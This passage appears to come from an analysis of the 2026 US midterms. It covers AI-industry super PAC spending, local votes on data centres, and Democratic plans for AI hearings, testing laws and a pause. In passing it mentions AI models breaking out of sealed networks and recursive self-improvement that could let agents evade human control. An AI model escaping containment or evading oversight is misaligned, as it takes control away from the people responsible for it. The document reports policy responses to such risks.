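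Combining crypto and AI spending makes the AI groups' defeat look much more expensive than it was. The morning after the election, White counted 12 competitive races with a declared winner. The side backed by crypto and AI groups had lost nine of them, and the groups had spent $74.7 million on those nine. But about $64 million of that was crypto money spent on the Ohio Senate race, where Democrat Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted. The groups spent roughly $11 million on the other eight races, and some of that was also crypto money.

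The Ohio race offers some evidence about AI as a campaign issue but very little about what AI industry money can achieve. Brown made data centres central to his campaign and called Husted "the face of data centers", according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026).

### Advertisements that avoided AI

The two main networks rarely mentioned AI in their advertisements. Before the March primary in Texas' 10th district, American Mission spent about $372,000 airing an ad that called the Republican Chris Gober a "Trump conservative" and "MAGA warrior". The ad's closest reference to AI was a mention of Gober's support for technology investment to "defeat China", The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. Gober won the nomination, backed by a total of $750,000 in advertising from Leading the Future, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary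 season* (2026).

This was a sensible way to win a Republican primary, but a victory for Gober showed nothing about Texans' views on AI regulation. The same was true in the autumn. Curi found on election day that the two networks had spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races, on advertisements that largely avoided AI.

The networks changed where they spent over the year. Sledge calculated that they put $50.7 million into primaries, mostly competitive ones. By 29 October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) had suggested that the biggest spending might still be ahead. Leading the Future instead spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank.

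Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which campaigns against corporate money in politics, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public "despises the data center buildout". Public Citizen would be inclined to see it that way, and a more mundane explanation is that a small sum spent on a near-certain winner can earn goodwill without the risk of making an enemy. But Altman also said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Because OpenAI's president was one of the largest donors, Altman's remark is better evidence than Claypool's that the strategy had disappointed its backers, although Altman may also have wanted to distance the company from it.

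The biggest spenders talked about other things, so voters heard about AI largely from smaller groups that wanted to make it an issue. The Guardrails Alliance attacked candidates from both parties in Arizona, Montana, North Carolina and California over their positions on AI. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, attacked Republicans in four states over their records on AI. In Kansas, the Alliance for a Better Future bought an advertisement that promoted AI and warned that politicians like Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit".

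### The primary in New York's 12th district

The networks' largest fight was over Alex Bores, in the Democratic primary in Manhattan on 23 June. Bores co-wrote the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the two networks' total at $21.3 million, and Fortune (2026) puts it at $27 million. Even by Sledge's estimate, the lowest of the three, spending on Bores made up more than two fifths of the networks' primary spending.

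Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had no large AI spending behind him. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children, jobs and the environment.

Bores lost despite having nearly twice as much AI money behind him as against him, and Lasher, who beat him, also supported regulation and had campaigned on AI safety. That makes the defeat a poor example of what AI companies can do to a critic, though it is often described as a warning. Leading the Future, which opposed Bores, did not publicly celebrate. One commentator told Axios that this was because the group knew it had not caused his defeat, but $8.1 million of hostile advertising could well have cost him votes. The result is harder to explain for Public First, which backed Bores and spent more than Leading the Future.

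### The Senate race in South Carolina

Among candidates in competitive general elections, Leading the Future spent the most on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Stan reports that two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million backing Graham. White puts the figure at nearly $4.1 million and notes that it covered the primary runoff as well as the general election.

The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called Graham "Data Center Darline" and won. The network's advertisements mostly avoided AI that year, so many voters probably heard about Graham's connection to the industry from Andrews. The network's money may therefore have hurt Graham by giving Andrews something to attack, while paying for messages that any Republican group could have run.

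Graham could have lost his seat even without millions from the AI industry behind him. Democrats also won Senate seats in Texas and Kansas, and White lists no AI super PAC spending in the Texas race and only $81,000 in Kansas. Their victory in a state as conservative as Graham's therefore doesn't prove that the industry's support made him lose.

### Two House races where groups wanted more regulation

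In North Carolina's 1st district, Leading the Future spent $509,000 to help the Republican Laurie Buckhout win the March primary. White lists no further help for her from the group. In the general election, the Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against Buckhout, and she lost to the Democratic incumbent, Representative Don Davis, in a newly redrawn district more favourable to Trump.

Donors who wanted more AI regulation had their clearest success in Colorado's 8th district, where the Democrat Manny Rutinel unseated the Republican Gabe Evans. Rutinel had sponsored what Curi calls the nation's first comprehensive AI bill. Public First's network spent $600,000 against Evans. You Can Push Back, a super PAC that is funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen but works mainly on AI regulation, had spent $977,000 supporting Rutinel in the primary.

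### The Democratic victory

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. By 4 December they had 260 House seats, at least 87 more than the Republicans, with two races uncalled. Lee (2026) wrote in *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years* that no party had won so large a House majority since 1990. Democrats also won a 56-seat majority in the Senate, according to the Associated Press report *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (ABC News, 2026).

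The swing went far beyond the races that AI groups cared about. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that by 5 November Democrats had gained a net 262 seats in state legislatures and Republicans had not added a member in any chamber. The Associated Press attributed the result to anger over high prices and the Iran war and to concern about corruption, but did not list AI among the reasons.

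Direct donations from AI companies and executives to candidates fit the same pattern. Speaker Johnson received $108,887 and won his safe Louisiana seat, according to Citation Needed. Representative Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, received $146,751 and lost a seat that already leaned Democratic.

### The votes on data centres

On 3 November voters also decided 41 local measures on data centres, and 40 of them went against the industry. Voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres and defeated 13 that would have helped or supported them. By 13 November, 46 of the year's 47 measures had gone against the industry, a count that also includes defeats of measures supporting data centres (McCauley 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*).

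| What voters did on 3 November | Measures |
|---|---|
| Approved full bans | 5 |
| Approved partial bans | 12 |
| Approved six-month moratoriums | 3 |
| Approved zoning, voter-approval or financial rules | 5 |
| Approved non-binding statements of opposition | 2 |
| Defeated non-binding statements of support | 7 |
| Defeated rezoning and other permissive measures | 6 |
| Rejected a stricter review of large projects | 1 |

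The last row is Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected, by 325 votes to 105, a proposal to require an independent technical review and a public hearing before the city approved a large development. According to *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026), Mayor Blake Hankey, who opposed the measure, objected to treating the result as a referendum on data centres. The measure would not have affected the data centre the town had already cleared the way for.

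The same caution applies to the other 40 measures. Twenty-one of the 41 were in Ohio and seven in Illinois, so they are a poor sample of the country. Places where residents are angry enough to collect signatures are also more likely to hold these votes. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, identified voters' concerns as electricity bills, land use and local control, none of which is a complaint about AI models themselves.

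The run of defeats ended on 1 December, when voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, allowed the local government to issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre already under construction (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). The vote was on the financing and could not directly decide whether the centre would be built.

### Whether voters punished the AI industry

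In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, published in TIME the day after the election, Chow (2026) wrote that anger over data centres had helped fuel Democratic victories. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". It had an obvious interest in this claim, which it could use to please its donors and warn politicians away from its rival. The Republicans it backed also did badly.

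White's list of competitive races shows the difficulty. With the crypto money taken out, the AI groups' spending looks like this:

| Race | AI groups' spending | Republican candidate's result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.1–4.8 million for Darline Graham | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques in the primary | Lost in November |
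| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in the primary; Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against | Lost in November |
| Colorado 8th | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Lost |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $171,000 for Ashley Hinson | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | AI groups: $81,000 for Roger Marshall | Lost |
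| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts in the primary | Won |

Eight of the nine Republicans lost. AI money supported seven of those eight, some of it from people who wanted light rules and some from people who wanted strict ones, and opposed the eighth, Evans. Marques' loss is the most awkward for Public First because the district had been redrawn to favour Republicans. Party is a simpler explanation for the results in the table than a backlash against the industry for resisting regulation, since in a backlash candidates with pro-regulation backers should have fared better.

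High success rates are no more informative. After the New York primary, CNBC found that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries, two had yet to face voters and only one, Jesse Jackson Jr., had lost. That is a strong record, but a primary is a contest within one party, and the money is often spent on messages unrelated to AI. Combining the AI and crypto industries can also mislead. Fortune (2026) reported in March that they "spent big and lost often" in the Illinois primaries, but several of the most expensive defeats were crypto's.

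The crypto network Fairshake is the clearest example of a record that looks better than it is. Its spokesman said it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. White, who is openly critical of both crypto and AI industry spending, found that it had won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. White's *Election results* defines a competitive race as one that forecasters rate as a toss-up or as leaning to one party. AI groups could produce a similar record by spreading money over safe seats. But their poor record in competitive seats is also misleading, because most of the candidates they backed there were Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans.

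A fair test would compare how much ground was lost by Republicans backed by AI industry money and by similar Republicans without it. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. Exit polls could help if they asked voters whether AI affected their choice, but no published exit poll appears to answer the question.

Votes in which party mattered less are better evidence for a backlash. The data centre measures had no party label, and all six that voters decided before November also went against data centres, so the national swing cannot explain the whole pattern. Axios reported that Doug Fiefia, a Republican, won a Utah state Senate race in June after attacking AI super PACs and resisting White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill. One state race is a small sample, but it shows a Republican could defy the industry and the president on AI and still win.

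Voters in many towns rejected data centres, and AI money did not save Republicans in competitive races. It is unknown whether AI caused any of them to lose. Ohio is probably the best place to look, since Brown campaigned heavily against data centres and a Bowling Green State University poll in October found that 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new ones. But Brown was also a well-known former senator running in a Democratic year, so the effect of the issue is hard to isolate even there.

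### What the results say about a pause

The Michigan Senate race came closest to testing support for a pause. El-Sayed had called for a halt to research on the most advanced systems, and by the election he also wanted a ban on superintelligence and a new cabinet-level agency, the main parts of Sanders' bill. He called AI the most important issue heading into election day, and the Guardrails Alliance backed him. He won the closely watched seat despite AI and crypto money for his opponent.

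That shows a candidate could endorse a pause and still win in a competitive state, but not that the pause won him votes. He tied AI to jobs and the cost of living. His opponent, Rogers, had also asked for a slowdown, so voters who wanted slower AI development could have chosen either man. Democrats with milder positions also won in less friendly states.

The local measures are even weaker evidence of how voters view an AI pause. Maine's three moratoriums only stop construction in three places for six months, and no voters anywhere were asked whether companies should stop training more powerful models. The Kansas advertisement that named Sanders did present one of his allies' arguments, that politicians should regulate AI, to voters as a threat. Roger Marshall lost, but the AI groups had spent only $81,000 there, too little to tell whether association with Sanders hurts or helps.

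Politicians may still act on the simpler explanation of the results. Before the election, Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* predicted that if several prominent supporters of data centres lost, others might embrace more moratoriums, pauses and audits. Husted and Graham, who had both faced attacks over data centres, lost. Members of Congress who conclude that voters want action on AI could restrict data centre construction, which is popular but falls well short of an AI pause.

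## The Democrats' plans for the new Congress

When the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, Democrats will chair every committee in both chambers. A Democratic chair will then be able to call the hearing Casar wanted in August, when only a Republican could call it. Casar still cannot call a hearing himself, and the Progressive Caucus, which he leads, has no power to summon anyone.

### Who is expected to run the committees

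Gioino (2026) writes in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that Sanders is set to return as chairman of the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. Gioino also expects Robert Garcia of California to lead House Oversight and Jim Himes of Connecticut to lead House Intelligence. Zoe Lofgren of California wants to lead the House Science Committee, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). The other people in the table are senior Democrats on their committees, who would normally become chairs.

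| Committee | Likely chair | Why it matters for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions | Bernie Sanders | Covers jobs and public health |
| Senate Commerce | Maria Cantwell of Washington | Has Sanders' bill to ban superintelligence |
| Senate Banking | Elizabeth Warren | Covers export controls, including those on chips |
| House Oversight | Robert Garcia | Can investigate almost anything; Casar is a member |
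| House Intelligence | Jim Himes | Covers spying and threats from abroad |
| House Science | Zoe Lofgren, if she wins the post | Covers research and technical standards |
| House Energy and Commerce | Frank Pallone of New Jersey | Covers consumer protection and much technology law |

All seven committees can issue subpoenas, and where that takes a committee vote, Democrats will have the numbers to win it without Republican help.

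In early 2024, when Sanders last chaired the committee, he scheduled a vote on subpoenaing the heads of the drug companies Johnson & Johnson and Merck, and they agreed to testify about prices. He could put the same pressure on Altman or Amodei. Job losses may be the easiest reason for him to call them in, because the subject fits his committee's remit better than models that break out of sealed networks, although chairs often stretch their remits.

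Sanders' bill has not advanced since it went to the Commerce Committee in September, Gioino reports. If he reintroduces it in the new Congress and it goes to Commerce again, the committee's chair will decide whether it gets a hearing.

### What the Senate leadership candidates promised on AI

Senate Democrats chose Chuck Schumer of New York as majority leader on 1 December. His challenger, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, received 12 votes (Lee, 2026, *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer*). The contest was mainly about whether the party needed a new leader, but both candidates also had to comment on AI.

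In a letter of 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado set out three priorities for the new majority: "affordability, accountability, and AI safety" (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He wanted the next leader to have a "day-one plan for responsible regulation", with outside evaluation of AI models, protection against cyberattacks and biological threats, and clear rules for holding companies accountable. He also asked the leader to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable versions of themselves.

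Van Hollen replied with a plan that went further. According to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026), he wanted mandatory independent evaluations of leading AI companies, legal liability for developers, and a ban on recursive self-improvement that could let AI agents evade human control. The week before, he had said that the Senate "moves like a glacier" compared with the risks of AI. Schumer's spokesperson told Giella that Schumer had been working for months with incoming chairs on an "ambitious AI agenda" and wanted to "hit the ground running" in January. The agenda would address risks to security, workers and consumers while keeping the country "at the forefront of innovation".

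Neither Schumer nor Van Hollen proposed an AI pause. Sanders and Michigan's Elissa Slotkin and Abdul El-Sayed had backed Van Hollen, according to MPR News' *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). The Senate's strongest critics of AI thus preferred a candidate who had proposed something milder than Sanders' bill.

The proposed ban on recursive self-improvement is the closest the party's mainstream has come to Sanders' position. How close depends on how the ban defines self-improvement, because leading models already write some of their own internal code, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026). A strict ban could stop much of the companies' research, while a loose one might forbid only research that no person supervises. Hickenlooper seems to want a looser ban. He told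 Fortune that AI may not need "unlimited" self-improvement, and he wants the United States to race China while regulating the most advanced models as it does nuclear weapons and aeroplanes (Gioino (2026), in *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*).

Several senators also want a new committee for AI. In September, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan Senate select committee (Keith (2026), in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*), and Hickenlooper suggested one in his letter. Van Hollen and Slotkin prefer a joint committee of both chambers. Slotkin's model is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress established in 1946. Unlike most joint committees, it could send bills to the floor.

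A committee like that could develop expertise that members now lack, and Congress could create it by resolution, without Trump's signature. But the existing chairs would have to give up some of their jurisdiction, and the resolution would have to grant the new committee subpoena power. A chair who already has that power would be better placed to question chief executives under oath early in 2027.

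### The bills Democrats plan to introduce

Democrats told Reuters in the week of the election that they planned bills to shield consumers from electricity costs tied to data centres, require independent testing of advanced AI, and clarify when companies are liable for harm. Lori Trahan's office said she would pursue the testing and liability bills. Lofgren promised "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation", and Schumer named energy costs among his priorities. In early December, Greg Landsman of Ohio was planning one large data centre bill combining proposals on electricity, water use and secrecy.

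These plans follow the election results fairly closely. Voters had complained about electricity bills, and a member from a competitive district can explain legislation on them in one sentence. Independent testing would deal with the July and August incidents more directly, since outsiders might notice what a company's own staff had missed, but neither measure would stop a company from training its next model.

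House Democrats had been preparing for a majority since December 2025, when Hakeem Jeffries created a commission on AI and the "innovation economy". Its co-chairs are Ted Lieu, Josh Gottheimer and Valerie Foushee, with Lofgren and Pallone serving ex officio. Sludge's *The Democrats' New AI Panel Is Led by Big Tech Allies* (2025) ranked them among the House Democrats with the deepest ties to the industry, citing shareholdings and campaign donations. Those ties are a reason to read their proposals closely, but Lieu has since challenged the companies by sponsoring the AI Kill Switch Act, and Foushee by joining Casar's bill to protect workers.

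Democrats have also disagreed about how to pass an AI law. In June, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described one group that preferred compromise with Republicans and another that wanted sweeping rules. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that by October some Democrats feared Republicans would push through their own bill between the election and January. There is no sign that Republicans have done so. The fear was reasonable, because Trump could sign a weak law in December and then veto every attempt to strengthen it.

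### Plans to question AI companies, and plans to investigate Nvidia

Within days of the election, Casar said again that AI executives should testify under oath. Among the likely chairs, Lofgren has done the most to prepare for such testimony. In October she and other senior House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI, to describe their security practices and report cases where their AI had acted in ways its designers did not intend. If she becomes a chair, she can subpoena this information.

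No likely chair appears to have announced a hearing with Altman or Amodei. Democrats have made firmer promises about Nvidia, the company whose chips train most advanced AI. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects lawmakers' statements about what they would investigate, and every entry for 23 November concerns Nvidia. The company's board had just reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive after pressure from Trump, and members of both parties were asking whether Nvidia had obeyed the controls on selling chips to China.

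Jeffries, who will be Speaker, promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and the Commerce Department. Schumer said Democrats would "wield their full power" to investigate the administration, Huang and other Nvidia executives. Warren said they "still owe Congress answers" about export controls. Himes, after a dispute over access to closed-door interviews with Huang, said his committee would pursue the matter "next year and beyond". On election night, Garcia had summed up his plans for the Oversight Committee as "Lawyer up." He later objected to a president influencing the board of a company the president had invested in.

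None of these statements is about whether AI companies can control their models. The Nvidia inquiry could crowd out that subject, because Garcia, Himes and Warren have limited investigators and hearing days. It also draws attention to China's access to American technology, which makes some members more eager to win the AI race than to slow it.

But the dispute has shown that Congress can get a chief executive to testify quickly when both parties are angry. Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, while Republicans still ran it, and acknowledged that smugglers had taken his company's advanced chips to China. Senator John Curtis of Utah and three Republican House members had joined the demands for answers, whereas no Republican signed Casar's request in August.

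Investigations of the administration could eventually extend to the AI companies. The law firm King & Spalding's *Where Do We Go From Here* predicted that a Democratic House would seek information from private companies when officials refused to provide it. The House could then subpoena an AI company mainly because of its dealings with the White House, such as the accord of 29 September. A committee chair who called Altman to a hearing on that accord could also ask him about the Hugging Face break-in.

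### Sanders' national emergency speech

Sanders told the Senate on Wednesday 2 December that AI was a national emergency. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) dates the speech to Tuesday, but *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) reported on Wednesday morning that Sanders had yet to give it. Common Dreams published *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) that afternoon.

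Sanders asked Congress for "immediate and bold action", meaning a law that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. This time he addressed the Senate rather than the companies. He plans to reintroduce his bill in 2027.

He cited the votes against data centres as "an unmistakable message" from the public, which they were, but only about data centres. He also pointed to November's outages in banking, air travel and email, which he said might be the beginning of "catastrophic breakdowns". The Trump administration insisted that the outages were unconnected, so they were weaker evidence than the break-ins that the AI companies had admitted.

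Sanders' best argument was that companies should bear the burden of proof. He said the state would shut down a restaurant that made its customers ill, while Congress was letting companies develop a product that leading experts feared could wipe out humanity. He conceded that those fears might turn out to be "misplaced" but would "rather be safe than sorry". This is a strong case for making companies show that their systems are safe, but it leads to a pause only if nobody can check a system's safety while development continues. Democrats who favour independent testing disagree with Sanders on that point.

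Sanders' declaration had no legal effect, because under the National Emergencies Act of 1976 only the president can declare a national emergency. Such a declaration lets the president use special powers that Congress has already written into other laws, and the president must specify which ones. None of those powers was written for halting AI training. Sanders worded his statement carefully, saying that AI was an emergency "in my view".

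No vote followed the speech, and no senator appears to have responded to it directly in public. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Sanders told CNN his colleagues were "beginning to wake up", but wondered whether they would do so fast enough.

Senator Slotkin moved much closer to Sanders' position within days. In an interview on 6 December, she called for an immediate pause on developing the most advanced AI models, on building data centres and on selling powerful chips to China. She had not called for this before, according to Popli (2026) in *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*. Slotkin presented the pause as a matter of national security, and Popli linked the timing of her call to Huang's testimony rather than to Sanders' speech.

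Slotkin, a former CIA analyst from a state that Trump won in 2024, may reach Democrats who would not follow Sanders. Her halt to chip sales partly answers the objection that China would catch up during a pause, though it has the same gap as the export ban in Sanders' March bill.

### How many votes a pause would have

The election brought a pause law much closer on paper. With the 260 House seats and 56 Senate seats that Democrats and their allies had won by early December, the sums look like this:

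| Step | Votes needed in a full chamber | Democrats and allied independents | Republicans needed | Needed from the other side in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260 | 0 | 4 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 | 13 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 | 76 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 | 20 |

The figures hold only if every Democrat votes for a pause, and very few have said they would. In the new Senate, only Sanders, Slotkin and El-Sayed appear to have called for one. They would need 57 more votes to end debate, including those of new Democrats from Kansas and Texas, whom MPR News counts among many moderates from Republican-leaning states. Slotkin and El-Sayed have not publicly committed to every part of Sanders' bill.

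In the House, Casar is the bill's only announced sponsor. The 20 House Democrats who wrote to OpenAI in October asked only that company to stay paused, and they could still vote against a law that also covered other companies. More members may support the bill privately. Support will be easier to count when Sanders and Casar reintroduce the bill and ask colleagues to sponsor it.

With 56 seats, Democrats could change the Senate's practice by majority vote and end the filibuster for legislation. A pause would then need 51 votes, but Trump could still veto it. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that he said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost. He has also repeatedly dismissed calls for compulsory AI rules, so ending the filibuster for a pause would achieve little while he is in office.

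Milder laws have better prospects. Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, the Republican who chairs House Energy and Commerce until January, said in October that he supported a kill switch for AI models that "go rogue". In September, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing leaders to hold a vote on their bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Newsweek cited a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, so a Republican could vote for some without much fear of losing votes.

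Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that "the probability of legislation is much higher than people anticipate". He suggested that Democrats could add AI rules to bills that Congress must pass every year. Trump would find it harder to veto a bill that also funds the armed forces. This might work for requirements on testing or incident reporting, which take up a few pages and have some Republican support. A pause on the industry's main work would be much harder to add to a defence bill, and at least four Republican senators would have to support it while the filibuster remains.

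Mills also thought a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition. It would have to be bad enough to win over 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican House members, or the president. The break-ins of July and August won over very few Republicans in Congress.

### Whether hearings could change what the companies do

Without a law, Democrats will depend on the power to investigate. Sanders' record gives one reason to think that can be enough. In January 2024 his committee began investigating four makers of asthma inhalers, and by the end of March three of them had promised to cap many patients' costs at $35 a month. A regulator was also pressing the companies over their patents, so the committee does not deserve all the credit, but the companies acted without a new law.

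AI companies may have similar reasons to make concessions. A committee chair could obtain the logs and internal warnings that OpenAI left out of its August reply, and a company that expects such records to become public has a reason to fix the problems first. Technology shares fell sharply on 5 November, and Reuters attributed the fall partly to fear that the new Congress would slow AI development. A bad hearing could cost Anthropic money, because it has been preparing to sell shares to the public.

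The prospect of hearings was affecting legal advice months before the election. In May, the law firm Covington advised companies in *Today's Press Release Could Be Tomorrow's Subpoena* (2026) to start preparing for Democratic committee chairs and to weigh their replies to current requests carefully. The advice was sound, although law firms earn money from investigations and so have an interest in making them seem imminent.

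It seems to have had limited effect. OpenAI and Anthropic still gave Casar incomplete answers in August, when a Democratic House was already likely. A subpoena is harder to put off than a letter, but a company can spend months negotiating what it covers, and Trump's Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute anyone who defied it. Executives can also tell a committee that they have already agreed to outside audits in the White House accord.

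Inhalers are also a poor comparison for a pause. A drug company can cap what patients pay and keep selling the same product, but an AI company that stops training new models risks losing customers to rivals. Hearings will not remove that risk. They are more likely to get the companies to publish records, report incidents sooner and watch their tests more closely, which are the changes Casar asked for in August. The pause Sanders wanted would still require the companies to agree or Trump to sign a law.
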